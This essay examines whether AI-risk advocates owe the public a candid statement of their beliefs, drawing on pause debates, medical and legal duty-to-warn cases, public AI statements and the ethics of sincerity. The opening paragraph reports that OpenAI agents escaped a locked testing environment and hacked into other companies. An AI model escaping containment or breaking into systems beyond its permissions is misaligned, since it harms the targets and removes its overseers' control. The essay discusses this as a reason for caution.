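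Mowshowitz's views show that someone can believe a risk is catastrophic without endorsing an immediate slowdown. Writing as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he said that if anyone built superintelligence, probably everybody on the planet would die. Yet until July 2026 he opposed forcing companies to slow down immediately, because the tools for doing so were poor and he thought it was too early. He did want the government to prepare for a later slowdown, and to make any company that failed safety tests pause until it passed them. He became more worried that month, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). After that, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt.

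Whether to support a bill depends partly on judgments that have little to do with AI. According to *AI Tech Brief AI's economic reckoning*, a political newsletter, many senior Democrats in the U.S. Congress say privately that they would gain nothing by publishing a bill on the most advanced AI before the next Congress, when they expect to control the House. A Democrat who wanted strict rules at once could oppose introducing a bill this year for that reason alone, so their silence about the bill would not show how dangerous they think AI is.

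### Two people who both say 20%

In an invented example, Helen and Karl both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Helen thinks that if the United States paused alone, the risk would rise to 22%, because less careful developers abroad would take the lead. Karl thinks an international pause would cut the risk to 8%, because researchers would have time to learn how to control AI systems. Karl campaigns for a pause and Helen argues against one, and neither is being dishonest.

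They may not even disagree about the facts, since they are talking about different pauses. Suppose they notice this and accept each other's figures. They still have to decide whether to campaign, and that depends on what a campaign would produce. Let *a* be the probability that it brings about an international pause, and *b* the probability that it brings about only an American one. Otherwise nothing changes. An international pause takes 12 points off the risk and an American one adds 2, so the expected change, in percentage points, is

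2*b* − 12*a*.

The campaign lowers the risk as long as an American pause is less than six times as likely as an international one. If Helen expects a 20% chance of an American pause and a 2% chance of an international one, she should think the campaign would raise the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If Karl puts both chances at 10%, he should think it would lower the risk by one percentage point. They now agree about the danger and about what each pause would do, but still give opposite advice because their political forecasts differ.

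Helen and Karl might also disagree about a pause's side effects. About 0.75% of the people alive die each year. Suppose that AI would have prevented all of those deaths, which is very generous to AI, that the catastrophe is extinction, and that only people alive today matter. An international pause that cut the risk by 12 percentage points would then save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 16 years. But pauses can last longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its older nuclear plants for three months and then turned this into a permanent phase-out. Helen might also fear that governments could enforce a long pause only by watching everyone who owns powerful computers. She might therefore reject even Karl's international pause, without thinking AI is any safer than he does.

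If Helen says only that a pause would be a mistake, most listeners will assume she thinks the danger is small, since that is the usual reason for opposing one. She can prevent this by saying that she puts the risk at 20% and thinks an American pause would increase it. Similarly, if Karl hides his doubts that an international pause is achievable, listeners may take his support for one as a forecast.

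### What "a saner world" assumes

Leahy and Alfour wanted people to say that in a saner world, AGI progress would already have stopped. This is a belief about policy, but it doesn't recommend anything, because it describes a hypothetical world. That makes it harder to classify than the other statements, and people in the thread disagreed about what it meant.

The clearest example is the commenter who would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years. The button works by itself, so nobody has to persuade China, inspect data centres or punish cheats. It also fixes the length of the stop. The only question left is whether 50 years without AGI would be better than what is likely to happen otherwise. The commenter's yes shows a good deal about how they see the danger, but not whether they would sign a treaty. They could consistently press the button and oppose every pause that a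 government has proposed.

The commenter who compared calling for a pause to endorsing degrowth also imagined their own magic button, which would halve everyone's consumption. They thought pressing it would probably solve climate change, but they still opposed pressuring scientists to endorse degrowth. Another participant then asked how they felt about "ideally, we'd stop all AI progress", which expresses the belief without demanding a policy.

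The word "saner" is much vaguer than a button, because it doesn't specify who has become saner. One commenter wrote that if they were running the United States, they would probably slow AI development considerably, but would mostly want safety standards like those in scaling policies, because strong international coordination was lacking. Another replied that whoever ran the United States would be in a great position to try to get that coordination. The first commenter had imagined a sensible US leader in an otherwise unchanged world, while the reply assumed that one sensible government could change the others.

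If everybody becomes saner, the answer is still uncertain. People wise enough to agree on a worldwide stop might also be careful enough to build AI safely, which would give them less reason to stop. But they would probably also be better at dealing with disease and poverty without AI, so they would lose less by waiting. An advocate who says "in a saner world we would stop" may have any of these worlds in mind. The button changes only one thing, so asking about it is a better way to find out what someone believes.

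The second half of the model statement, about the chance that everyone dies "if we don't" stop, is also ambiguous. A commenter pointed out that this could mean not stopping today or never stopping. The commenter thought the statement was obviously false on the first reading, and that hardly anyone was considering the case described by the second. People who agreed about the risk could easily have disagreed about whether to sign.

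Listeners often take a remark about an ideal world as a call to action, because people rarely describe an ideal that they don't want others to pursue. An advocate can prevent this by stating the ideal and the current proposal together. They could say, "I'd stop all of this for 50 years if I could. I don't think any government can do that now, so I'm asking you to require safety tests." A commenter in the thread suggested that organisations do this, but could imagine many situations where it wouldn't be appropriate. People disagree about whether advocates are obliged to state the ideal, since policy views are beliefs too.

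### Disclosing a risk and recommending a treatment

Doctors have long experience of separating the description of a danger from advice about what to do. The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% chance of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this, because serious harm to the baby was rare and because she thought that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't think was in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy.

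The court found for Montgomery. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in a treatment they recommend, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The doctor can still recommend a vaginal delivery, but can't keep quiet about the risk to make sure the patient agrees.

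Like the obstetrician, Helen could be tempted to withhold the risk, because she thinks that people who hear about the 20% will demand an American pause, which she believes would make things worse. The ruling suggests that she should tell them anyway and explain why she opposes the pause. Patients must also hear about the alternatives, so by analogy Helen should mention that some experts want an international pause, even if she recommends something else. Doctors have more discretion over alternatives, however. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that a doctor needn't discuss a treatment they don't consider reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement.

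The comparison is weaker in other respects. The obstetrician owed Montgomery information because Montgomery was her patient, but most advocates have no such relationship with their audience. The 9–10% figure came from the records of many births, whereas a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe is one person's judgement about something that has never happened, and another expert might say 1%. An advocate who discloses the number should say that it is a personal judgement, or the audience will take it for a measurement.

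The biggest difference is who decides. Montgomery could have chosen a caesarean for herself, but nobody can decline the risk from AI on their own, because any pause has to bind people who don't want it. So someone who hears about the risk needs to know what governments could do and how well it might work, far more than a patient needs to know about hospital politics. Medicine shows that a person can disclose a risk honestly without recommending a remedy, but not that disclosure alone is enough to help the public choose.

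### Four public statements

Since 2023, people worried about AI have signed four well-known joint statements. The wording of these statements commits the signatories to quite different things, though many readers treat all four as calls to stop AI.

The plainest recommendation is the pause letter of March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs don't pause quickly. The letter contains no estimate of the risk. Its warning about losing control of civilisation is phrased as a question, alongside questions about propaganda and jobs. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. The signatories included Elon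 Musk, Leahy, Soares and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers.

Many signatories did not believe what an outsider would assume. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Some wanted to alert regulators or the public, and one thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious.

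The sample is small and the paper was not peer reviewed, so the proportions may be unrepresentative. But the individual cases show the opposite of the problem Leahy and Alfour complained about, which was that people wanted a stop and wouldn't say so. Some of these signatories had publicly called for a pause that they thought unrealistic or mistaken. The organisers acknowledged in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not every signatory agreed with them completely, and that most had first learned of the letter when asked to sign.

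In the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, the signatories say that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They give no probability, so somebody who puts the risk at 1% could sign. Signing commits them to the belief that the risk is real and serious enough to deserve great effort, which is close to calling it unacceptable. It doesn't commit them to a pause or any other remedy.

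According to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), more than 350 people initially signed the shorter statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading companies. Even those who signed the shorter statement didn't necessarily share a belief about extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later wrote on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction".

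In the October 2025 superintelligence statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, the signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This falls between an ideal and a detailed recommendation, because the signatories want a ban but don't say which governments should impose it, how to recognise superintelligence before it exists, or who would enforce the rules. Mowshowitz, who signed, read it as a call to stop anything likely to produce superintelligence under present conditions, not to pause AI now.

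Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thought the statement's vagueness was a serious fault. He argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because it would require a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that people may oppose something before anyone has drafted the law. But someone who calls for a ban should at least think that some enforceable version would be better than no ban. Ball doubted this, so he was right not to sign.

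The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A later copy of the institute's website shows 134,015 signatures. The statement mentions extinction only in its introductory paragraph, at the end of a list that begins with economic obsolescence, so a signatory might mainly be worried about jobs.

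"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is harder to classify. The signatories ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a definite request to a particular government, but only to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they want the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories are more direct about the danger than the pause letter was, warning of "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but they do not mention extinction.

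Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. So did Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing it would be negligent. His two decisions are consistent. A person who thinks a ban would be dangerous can still want governments to learn how a slowdown might work. (What the signatories owe their employers, or the public, as employees is a separate matter.)

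### Why saying less gathers more signatures

If people sign a text only when they agree with every claim in it, adding a claim can never produce more signatures. Suppose a text makes five claims and 80% of the people asked accept each one. Only about 33% will accept the whole text if their opinions on the five claims are unrelated, but up to 80% could if the same people tend to accept every claim. Organisers who want signatures from a particular group therefore have a strong reason to cut any claim that isn't essential.

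Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave this kind of reason for keeping the extinction statement short. According to Roose, he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about specific dangers and remedies, and thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. Mowshowitz identified similar choices in "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for preparation instead of immediate action, used "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't spell out how bad the outcome could be. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had done about as well as possible, because a blunter letter would have had fewer or less important signatories.

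The totals don't prove this explanation, because the statements were open to different groups. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, which has far more signatures than the extinction statement although it demands much more. The organisers of the extinction statement mainly wanted experts and public figures, and "Pacing the Frontier" was only for employees of AI companies. Better evidence is that the heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement, which named no policy, after few people at those companies had signed the pause letter. The explanation is also incomplete, because Vardi signed the pause letter although he disagreed with almost all of it. Benjamin Rosman, another signatory, told Struckman and Kupiec that "you weigh it up" and sign if the overall sentiment matches your own. Extra claims deter such people only if the claims change the overall balance.

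Soares thought that "Pacing the Frontier" compromised too much to gain signatures. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that people should be able to say this, especially with the word "may" in it, but believed that many signatories would not have signed a letter containing "stop". His belief is a guess, since nobody circulated both versions. Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of AI systems hacking companies, while some signatories meant that AI could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz accepted that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and defended it. The letter is less misleading than Soares's complaint suggests because it openly warns about losing control, but a reader could still finish it without learning that some signatories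 fear everyone will die.

A signature on a short text therefore shows only the minimum that a person believes, and sometimes not even that. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier" and wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who uses the name viemccoy, signed and wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Readers can see this disagreement only because both signatories added comments. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, includes 1,134 signatories, of whom only 70 had left a public comment and 267 had signed anonymously.

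## Whether the public is owed the belief

Some of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" fear that AI will kill everyone, but the letter doesn't mention this fear. Whether they did anything wrong depends on what advocates owe the public. They might only have to avoid deceiving people, which would allow them to keep quiet. They might also have to answer truthfully if asked what they believe. Or they might have to volunteer the belief, as Leahy and Alfour demanded. The main arguments for a duty appeal to the danger people are in, their right to know about it, and what citizens owe one another when they ask for laws. These arguments, if they succeed, support duties of quite different strengths.

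### The duty to warn

The simplest argument treats an AI expert like anyone else who notices a danger.

1. Anyone who knows of a grave danger to other people, and can warn them at little cost, ought to warn them.
2. Some advocates know of a grave danger to everybody from AI.
3. They can warn the public at little cost.
4. So they ought to warn the public.

This argument would require advocates to volunteer the belief, because people who don't know they are in danger won't think to ask about it.

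The best-known legal ruling on warnings is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his therapist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help confine Poddar for observation. Officers picked him up, decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then told staff to take no further steps. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October. This was the parents' account, which the court accepted only to decide whether they had a case. It ruled that they could sue the therapists for failing to warn her.

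The ruling is narrower than premise 1. Under the common law, people generally have no duty to warn someone of danger from a third person. The court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. Such a relationship with either the dangerous person or the likely victim is enough to create a duty. The police had held Poddar in custody but had no such relationship with him or Tarasoff, so they owed her no warning.

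The relationship matters because it determines who has to speak. Many people may know of a danger, and a rule making them all liable for keeping quiet would be hard to apply. Staff at an AI company have some connection with the source of the danger, because their employer is building it. Campaigners and university researchers usually have none, so *Tarasoff* gives little support to the claim that they must speak.

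But courts only decide when a person has to pay damages, and people often have moral duties that the law doesn't enforce. Most people would blame a swimmer who knew about a deadly current and silently watched a family wade in, even if the swimmer had never met them. So the lack of a relationship doesn't refute premise 1. It does make the duty easier to share, because the swimmer probably doesn't have to warn the family if a lifeguard already has.

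This is a serious problem for the argument, because plenty of people have already warned about AI. Tarasoff didn't know she was in danger, while anyone who follows the news has heard that some experts fear extinction. But the public can't easily tell how common or how strong this fear is among experts. Few researchers answered the AI Impacts survey, and the experts who give interviews may be unusual. When another expert states the belief, the public gets a slightly better idea of what experts think.

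Even a very small effect could matter. If one advocate's candour lowered the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, it would save an expected 80 of the 8 billion people alive today. But nobody can detect an effect that small, and if candour raised the risk by the same amount, it would cause an expected 80 deaths. The argument therefore depends less on an advocate's influence than on whether warnings help at all.

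### What a therapist has to know before warning

Premise 2 is that advocates "know" of a danger, but they only believe there is one. The therapists in *Tarasoff* had a similar defence. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists can't reliably predict violence, and that their predictions of it are wrong more often than right.

The Supreme Court of California accepted that prediction was difficult but didn't think this removed the duty. Therapists need only show the skill that is normal in their profession, and these therapists had predicted the killing. In an earlier case, the court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could lock someone up as a mentally disordered sex offender. But it reasoned that a therapist can give a warning on weaker evidence, because a warning deprives nobody of their liberty. The court thought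 that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save.

This distinction fits the AI dispute well. Stating a belief about AI risk is like warning Tarasoff, while a government-imposed pause is like confinement because it restricts what people may do. An advocate can therefore have enough evidence to warn the public without having enough to recommend a pause. The comparison is imperfect because a mistaken public warning about AI can frighten millions of people, whereas a mistaken warning about Poddar would mainly have harmed him. The court didn't want therapists to pass on every threat, since patients carry out few of them. Likewise, advocates don't need to announce occasional fears about AI.

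One judge, Stanley Mosk, agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted that Poddar would kill. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they should have noticed but didn't, because he thought professional standards meant little when predictions were so unreliable. His narrower rule would still cover the advocates Leahy and Alfour criticised, since they supposedly hold the belief already.

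Mosk also doubted that the therapists should have had to do more than tell the police. Some AI advocates could make a similar argument, because they tell officials in private what they won't say on television. The majority answered that the therapists knew Poddar was free and still dangerous, so their failed attempt to confine him didn't end their duty to Tarasoff. By the same reasoning, an advocate who warns a minister and sees nothing done still has a duty to tell the public.

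Whether premise 3 is true depends on how much speaking would damage an advocate's career and influence. It can be true of a retired professor but false of someone whose job depends on a minister's goodwill. If the damage would be severe, this argument doesn't show that the advocate has a duty to volunteer their beliefs.

### The right to know

In 1961 an American medical journal published a survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Moore (2018) recalls that some of these doctors feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and others thought treatment was futile. He takes the case as a reminder that experts often distrust the public, just as the public often distrusts experts. Many of these patients could have done nothing about the disease, but they might have wanted to see their children or settle their affairs.

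Watson (2021), in *The Right to Know*, explains why keeping such secrets is wrong by appealing to *epistemic rights*, which are rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. According to Habgood-Coote's (2022) review, also titled *The Right to Know*, Watson holds that a doctor who withholds information violates the patient's epistemic rights as well as doing medical harm, and that such violations insult people as well as injuring them. The argument might apply to AI as follows.

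1. People who face a grave risk that others have created have a right to the information they need to consent to it or object.
2. AI companies are creating such a risk for everybody.
3. What experts believe about the size of the risk is part of this information.
4. So experts owe the public a statement of what they believe.

Most people can't judge the technical evidence about AI risk for themselves and learn about it mainly through experts' conclusions, so a right to the evidence would be of little use without the conclusions. This answers the objection that Premise 3 may seem to confuse facts with opinions, since the blood-sugar level a patient is entitled to know is a measurement, and nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the *Montgomery* case, the British judges asked whether a reasonable patient would consider a risk significant. Most people would surely consider it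 significant that an adviser helping to write AI law sees a 25% chance of a takeover.

The conclusion is a bigger problem, because even if people have a right to some information, that doesn't settle who has to give it to them. Habgood-Coote reports that, for Watson, an epistemic claim-right corresponds to an enforceable duty. A patient can enforce the right to a diagnosis against their own doctor, but not against every other doctor who happens to recognise the symptoms. One of Watson's main examples of a violation is Purdue Pharmaceutical's misinformation about OxyContin, a painkiller it sold. An academic who studies AI, sells nothing and keeps quiet is in a very different position.

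Enforcing such a duty against everyone who holds the belief would also violate two other rights in Watson's framework, freedom of speech and privacy, because it would take a law requiring researchers to publish their fears. Defenders of the argument could drop enforcement and say that the duty is only moral. They would then have to explain why it falls on people who neither created the risk nor promised to inform anyone.

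The best explanation is that some people invite others to rely on them. An expert who briefs senators or writes newspaper columns about AI has taken on part of the work of informing the public, as a doctor takes on a patient. If a senator asks how dangerous AI is and the expert evades the question, the expert withholds information they offered to supply. On this argument, such experts have a duty to answer as well as a duty not to mislead. A duty to volunteer their beliefs falls mainly on people who create the risk or have evidence about it that others can't get. For everyone else, the argument implies only a duty not to misinform.

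### Sincerity in democratic debate

A pause or a licensing law would bind people who don't want it, and they would have grounds to complain if its supporters concealed why they want it.

1. Citizens who ask for a law are asking the state to use force against people who may disagree.
2. They owe those people the reasons that move them to ask for it.
3. An advocate who asks for an AI law because of catastrophic risk, but cites only a milder worry, doesn't give the reason that moves them.
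4. So that advocate owes the public the belief about catastrophic risk.

Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defended a principle of this kind in a 2011 article, "The Sincerity of Public Reason". Bistagnino quotes it in *Deliberation without sincerity*: a person ought to advocate a proposal if and only if they believe that some reason justifies it and publicly give that reason as sufficient. Schwartzman argued that people who fail to justify their political claims to other citizens don't respect those citizens as reasonable. He also argued that if everyone expects insincere reasons, public debate becomes much less useful for finding out which proposals are good.

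But this principle is weaker than premise 2. It requires speakers to give a reason they consider good enough, which may not be the one that moves them most. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, gives the example of three judges who agree about the outcome of a case. One believes either of two legal reasons would be sufficient, but prefers the one his colleagues reject. He writes a unanimous opinion based on the other reason and never mentions his preference.

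Schwartzman thinks this judge has done his duty, because the judge believes the reason he gave and the people bound by the decision can examine it. If he also disclosed his preferred reason, readers might learn something useful about how the law should develop, but duty doesn't require it. A citizen who asks for a law has much less power than a judge, whose decisions take effect by force, so it would be odd if citizens had to disclose more than judges do.

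This result applies to the adviser who talks about bioweapons but worries more about a takeover. If the adviser supports a bill on laboratory security and thinks the danger from bioweapons fully justifies it, they can sincerely cite bioweapons alone. But if the bill would require a government licence for every large AI model, and the adviser would consider this excessive if bioweapons were the only danger, they shouldn't present bioweapons as a sufficient reason. To check, an advocate can ask whether they would still support the bill if their chief worry turned out to be groundless.

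Premise 2 has some support. *Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, describes someone who opposes affirmative action in the United States because they dislike black people. There are respectable reasons for opposing the policy, but without the dislike this person would oppose it less strongly or not at all. The essay denies that they are a reasonable participant in public debate.

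The bioweapons adviser's hidden reason may affect what they ask for next. A senator who agrees to stricter laboratory rules may want to know that the adviser sees these rules as a first step towards limiting AI development. The reason isn't shameful, though, so the example doesn't show that the adviser is acting badly.

Bistagnino would permit some strategy of this kind but forbid what she calls cheating. An advocate who promotes one measure to achieve a further aim is acting strategically if the reason they give is compatible with that aim, and cheating if it isn't. Someone who wants to slow AI development could support safety tests by saying that the tests will catch dangerous models. They would be cheating if they told a senator that the tests would help companies release models faster while hoping they would slow releases.

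Bistagnino also questions why debate should need sincerity. If the point is to discover which policy is right, a good argument should help whether or not the speaker believes it. That holds when listeners can check the argument themselves. On AI they often can't, so they treat an expert's reliance on an argument as evidence that it is sound. An expert who relies on an argument they privately find weak therefore misleads these listeners.

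The duty of sincerity arises only when somebody asks for a law, whereas the duty to warn arises from believing in a danger, whether or not the speaker wants a law. A researcher who privately expects a catastrophe but asks for no policy therefore doesn't violate Schwartzman's principle by staying silent. Under the same principle, Ricardo Baeza-Yates shouldn't have signed a pause letter he disagreed with, even if he was completely open about his view of the danger.

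### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to announce

Critics of these arguments can object that the beliefs aren't worth announcing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think that putting probabilities on AI catastrophe makes speculation look like measurement. They accept that existential risks are always somewhat speculative, and that by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and spend little time on other speculative risks, such as an alien invasion.

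An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting earlier fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count, and no tested theory of AI takeover to use instead. The AI Impacts survey also gives the critics some support, because round-number answers may explain much of the jump in its median. If officials treat such an estimate as a scientific result, an advocate who announces it may leave them worse informed than if the advocate had said nothing.

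Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, starts from the rule, used in dangerous activities, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. Price, a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre on existential risk, borrows an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, although most turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

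The same reasoning applied to the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its rocket seals, warned in a memo that a seal failure could cost lives. Six months later, the night before a launch in freezing weather, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers overruled them after pressure from NASA, and all seven people aboard died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. The engineers had good reason to speak even without settling the number.

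Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to how much AI risk is acceptable. It has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thinks people might treat that rate as the highest risk of extinction anyone could accept. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, 10%, is a million times higher. Even if the researchers had exaggerated the danger ten thousandfold, it would still be 100 times above Price's limit. The comparison is loose, since a flight lasts hours and the survey question covered no fixed period. But it shows why the risk isn't safe to ignore just because the estimates are unreliable. Ignoring it would require good evidence that it was tiny, and if the critics are right that the risk is hard to estimate, such evidence is hard to find.

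Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nobody has reliable evidence about aliens either. Price would answer that we should listen to experts where there are any. A substantial group of leading AI scientists takes the danger from AI seriously, and no comparable group expects an alien invasion. This is a reasonable way to separate the cases, although experts can share a mistake.

Price's rule also has a limit that helps his opponents, because it works only when a false alarm does far less harm than a missed danger. A false alarm in a newspaper article does fairly little harm, but a needless pause lasting decades might do much more. The rule therefore gives much stronger support for taking the risk seriously and talking about it than for any particular pause. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the probabilities in policy, but an advocate could share that objection and still tell the public what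 they fear.

Leaving an uncertain danger out of an official estimate can mislead people too. *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer, 2014) discusses the fourth report of the UN climate panel, which had to project sea levels when nobody knew how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might break up. The panel's table gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, which the panel said excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. A hurried reader could still take 59 centimetres as the worst case, when it was only the top of the range for the processes scientists could model.

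Keohane and his co-authors want scientists to explain what they know in a form other people can use, while being honest and presenting their estimates of uncertainty. An AI adviser who mentions only the risks that have good data repeats the climate panel's omission, but without the footnote disclosing it. There are statistics on fraud and deepfakes but not on an AI takeover. If the adviser leaves out a takeover for that reason, the total danger looks smaller and better understood than the adviser thinks it is. The adviser can avoid this without false precision by saying, "I also worry about something much worse, and I can't put a reliable number on it."

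### Whether warnings do more harm than good

Another objection is that warnings make the technology sound impressive. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which argued that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price criticises the editorial for questioning scientists' motives and dismissing the danger without the expertise to do so. But warnings could help companies even if everyone who gives them is sincere and right.

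There is some evidence that this has happened. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in the field, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman had reasons to enjoy saying this about a critic, and we can't tell from one post what would have happened otherwise. Still, if he is even partly right, the early warnings drew in some of the people who built the systems.

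The objection that warnings advertise AI is weaker now. When few people had heard of AGI, a warning could introduce an investor to the idea. By 2026 companies were advertising these systems themselves, so investors hardly needed alarmed researchers to tell them AI was powerful. Advocates can also choose words that are less useful as advertising. "The people building these systems can't control them" would probably be less useful in a brochure than "these systems will be smarter than any human." The objection is a reason to word warnings carefully, but a much weaker reason to stay silent.

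In a 1989 interview with the magazine *Discover*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a related problem. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats. But they also wanted to prevent a disaster, and for that they needed media coverage, which is easier to get with frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both. His critics have often left out that hope when quoting the passage.

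Schneider described a temptation to make the danger sound more certain than it was. Most advocates in the AI dispute face the opposite temptation, because they think they will lose their audience if they state a frightening belief. A rule that let advocates say whatever works would allow both, and listeners would have to guess whether each expert had exaggerated or understated the danger. Schneider's more useful answer is that an advocate can look for the most effective honest statement, for instance by choosing a good example or a short sentence.

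The philosopher Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). Using climate science as his case, he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. People can learn from experts in several ways, some of which don't depend on what an individual expert believes. For example, if a climate scientist reports a well-established result despite privately doubting it, the audience still learns something true, because the result rests on the work of a whole field. Openness can even be counterproductive, since seeing how scientists argue and revise their work may confuse people about results that are sound.

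John instead proposes the rule that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking". A wishful thinker believes something because they want it to be true, and a wishful speaker presents something as true because they want the audience to believe it.

Several philosophers disagree with John. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, objects that John's view is paternalistic because it would let experts lie or conceal things to keep the public's trust. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John's case looks weak once science journalism is considered. A journalist who interviews one scientist usually has to rely on that scientist's word.

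John's argument also seems weaker for AI than for climate change. It works best where a field has reached a well-supported conclusion that matters more than any one member's opinion, as in climate science, where a scientist who suppresses a personal doubt may be protecting an established result. Experts on AI risk haven't reached such a conclusion. Their estimates range from almost zero to above 90%, so a researcher who suppresses a personal fear is removing part of the evidence about what researchers think. And calling bioweapons the main danger because senators respond well to the topic, as an adviser might, looks very much like wishful speaking. John's rule would therefore condemn some of the conduct that Leahy and Alfour complained about, though it wouldn't require anyone to volunteer a belief.

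Candour may also reduce the public's trust in experts. *Lying increases trust in science*, an article on scientific transparency, concludes that disclosing good news increases trust and disclosing bad news reduces it. It calls this deeply problematic and favours teaching people that science is fallible over lying to them. But *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), a bioethics post from Impact Ethics, warns that trust erodes when people suspect somebody is withholding information "for their own good".

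Both claims can be true, because bad news can damage trust at once and concealment can damage it later if people find out. Concealment therefore helps only those who can keep the secret. AI advocates would struggle to keep it, because colleagues resign and describe private conversations, and anonymous estimates appear in published surveys. Someone who trusts an adviser only because they don't know what the adviser believes might also reasonably feel that the adviser never earned that trust.

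### What a dutiful statement contains

Experts who give a number as a warning should also explain how sound it is. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the scientist Baruch Fischhoff argues that expert knowledge has little practical value unless people know how sound it is, and that experts owe decision-makers "candid assessments of what they do and do not know". Too much confidence misleads people, but if an expert is too hesitant, people will listen to someone who exaggerates instead.

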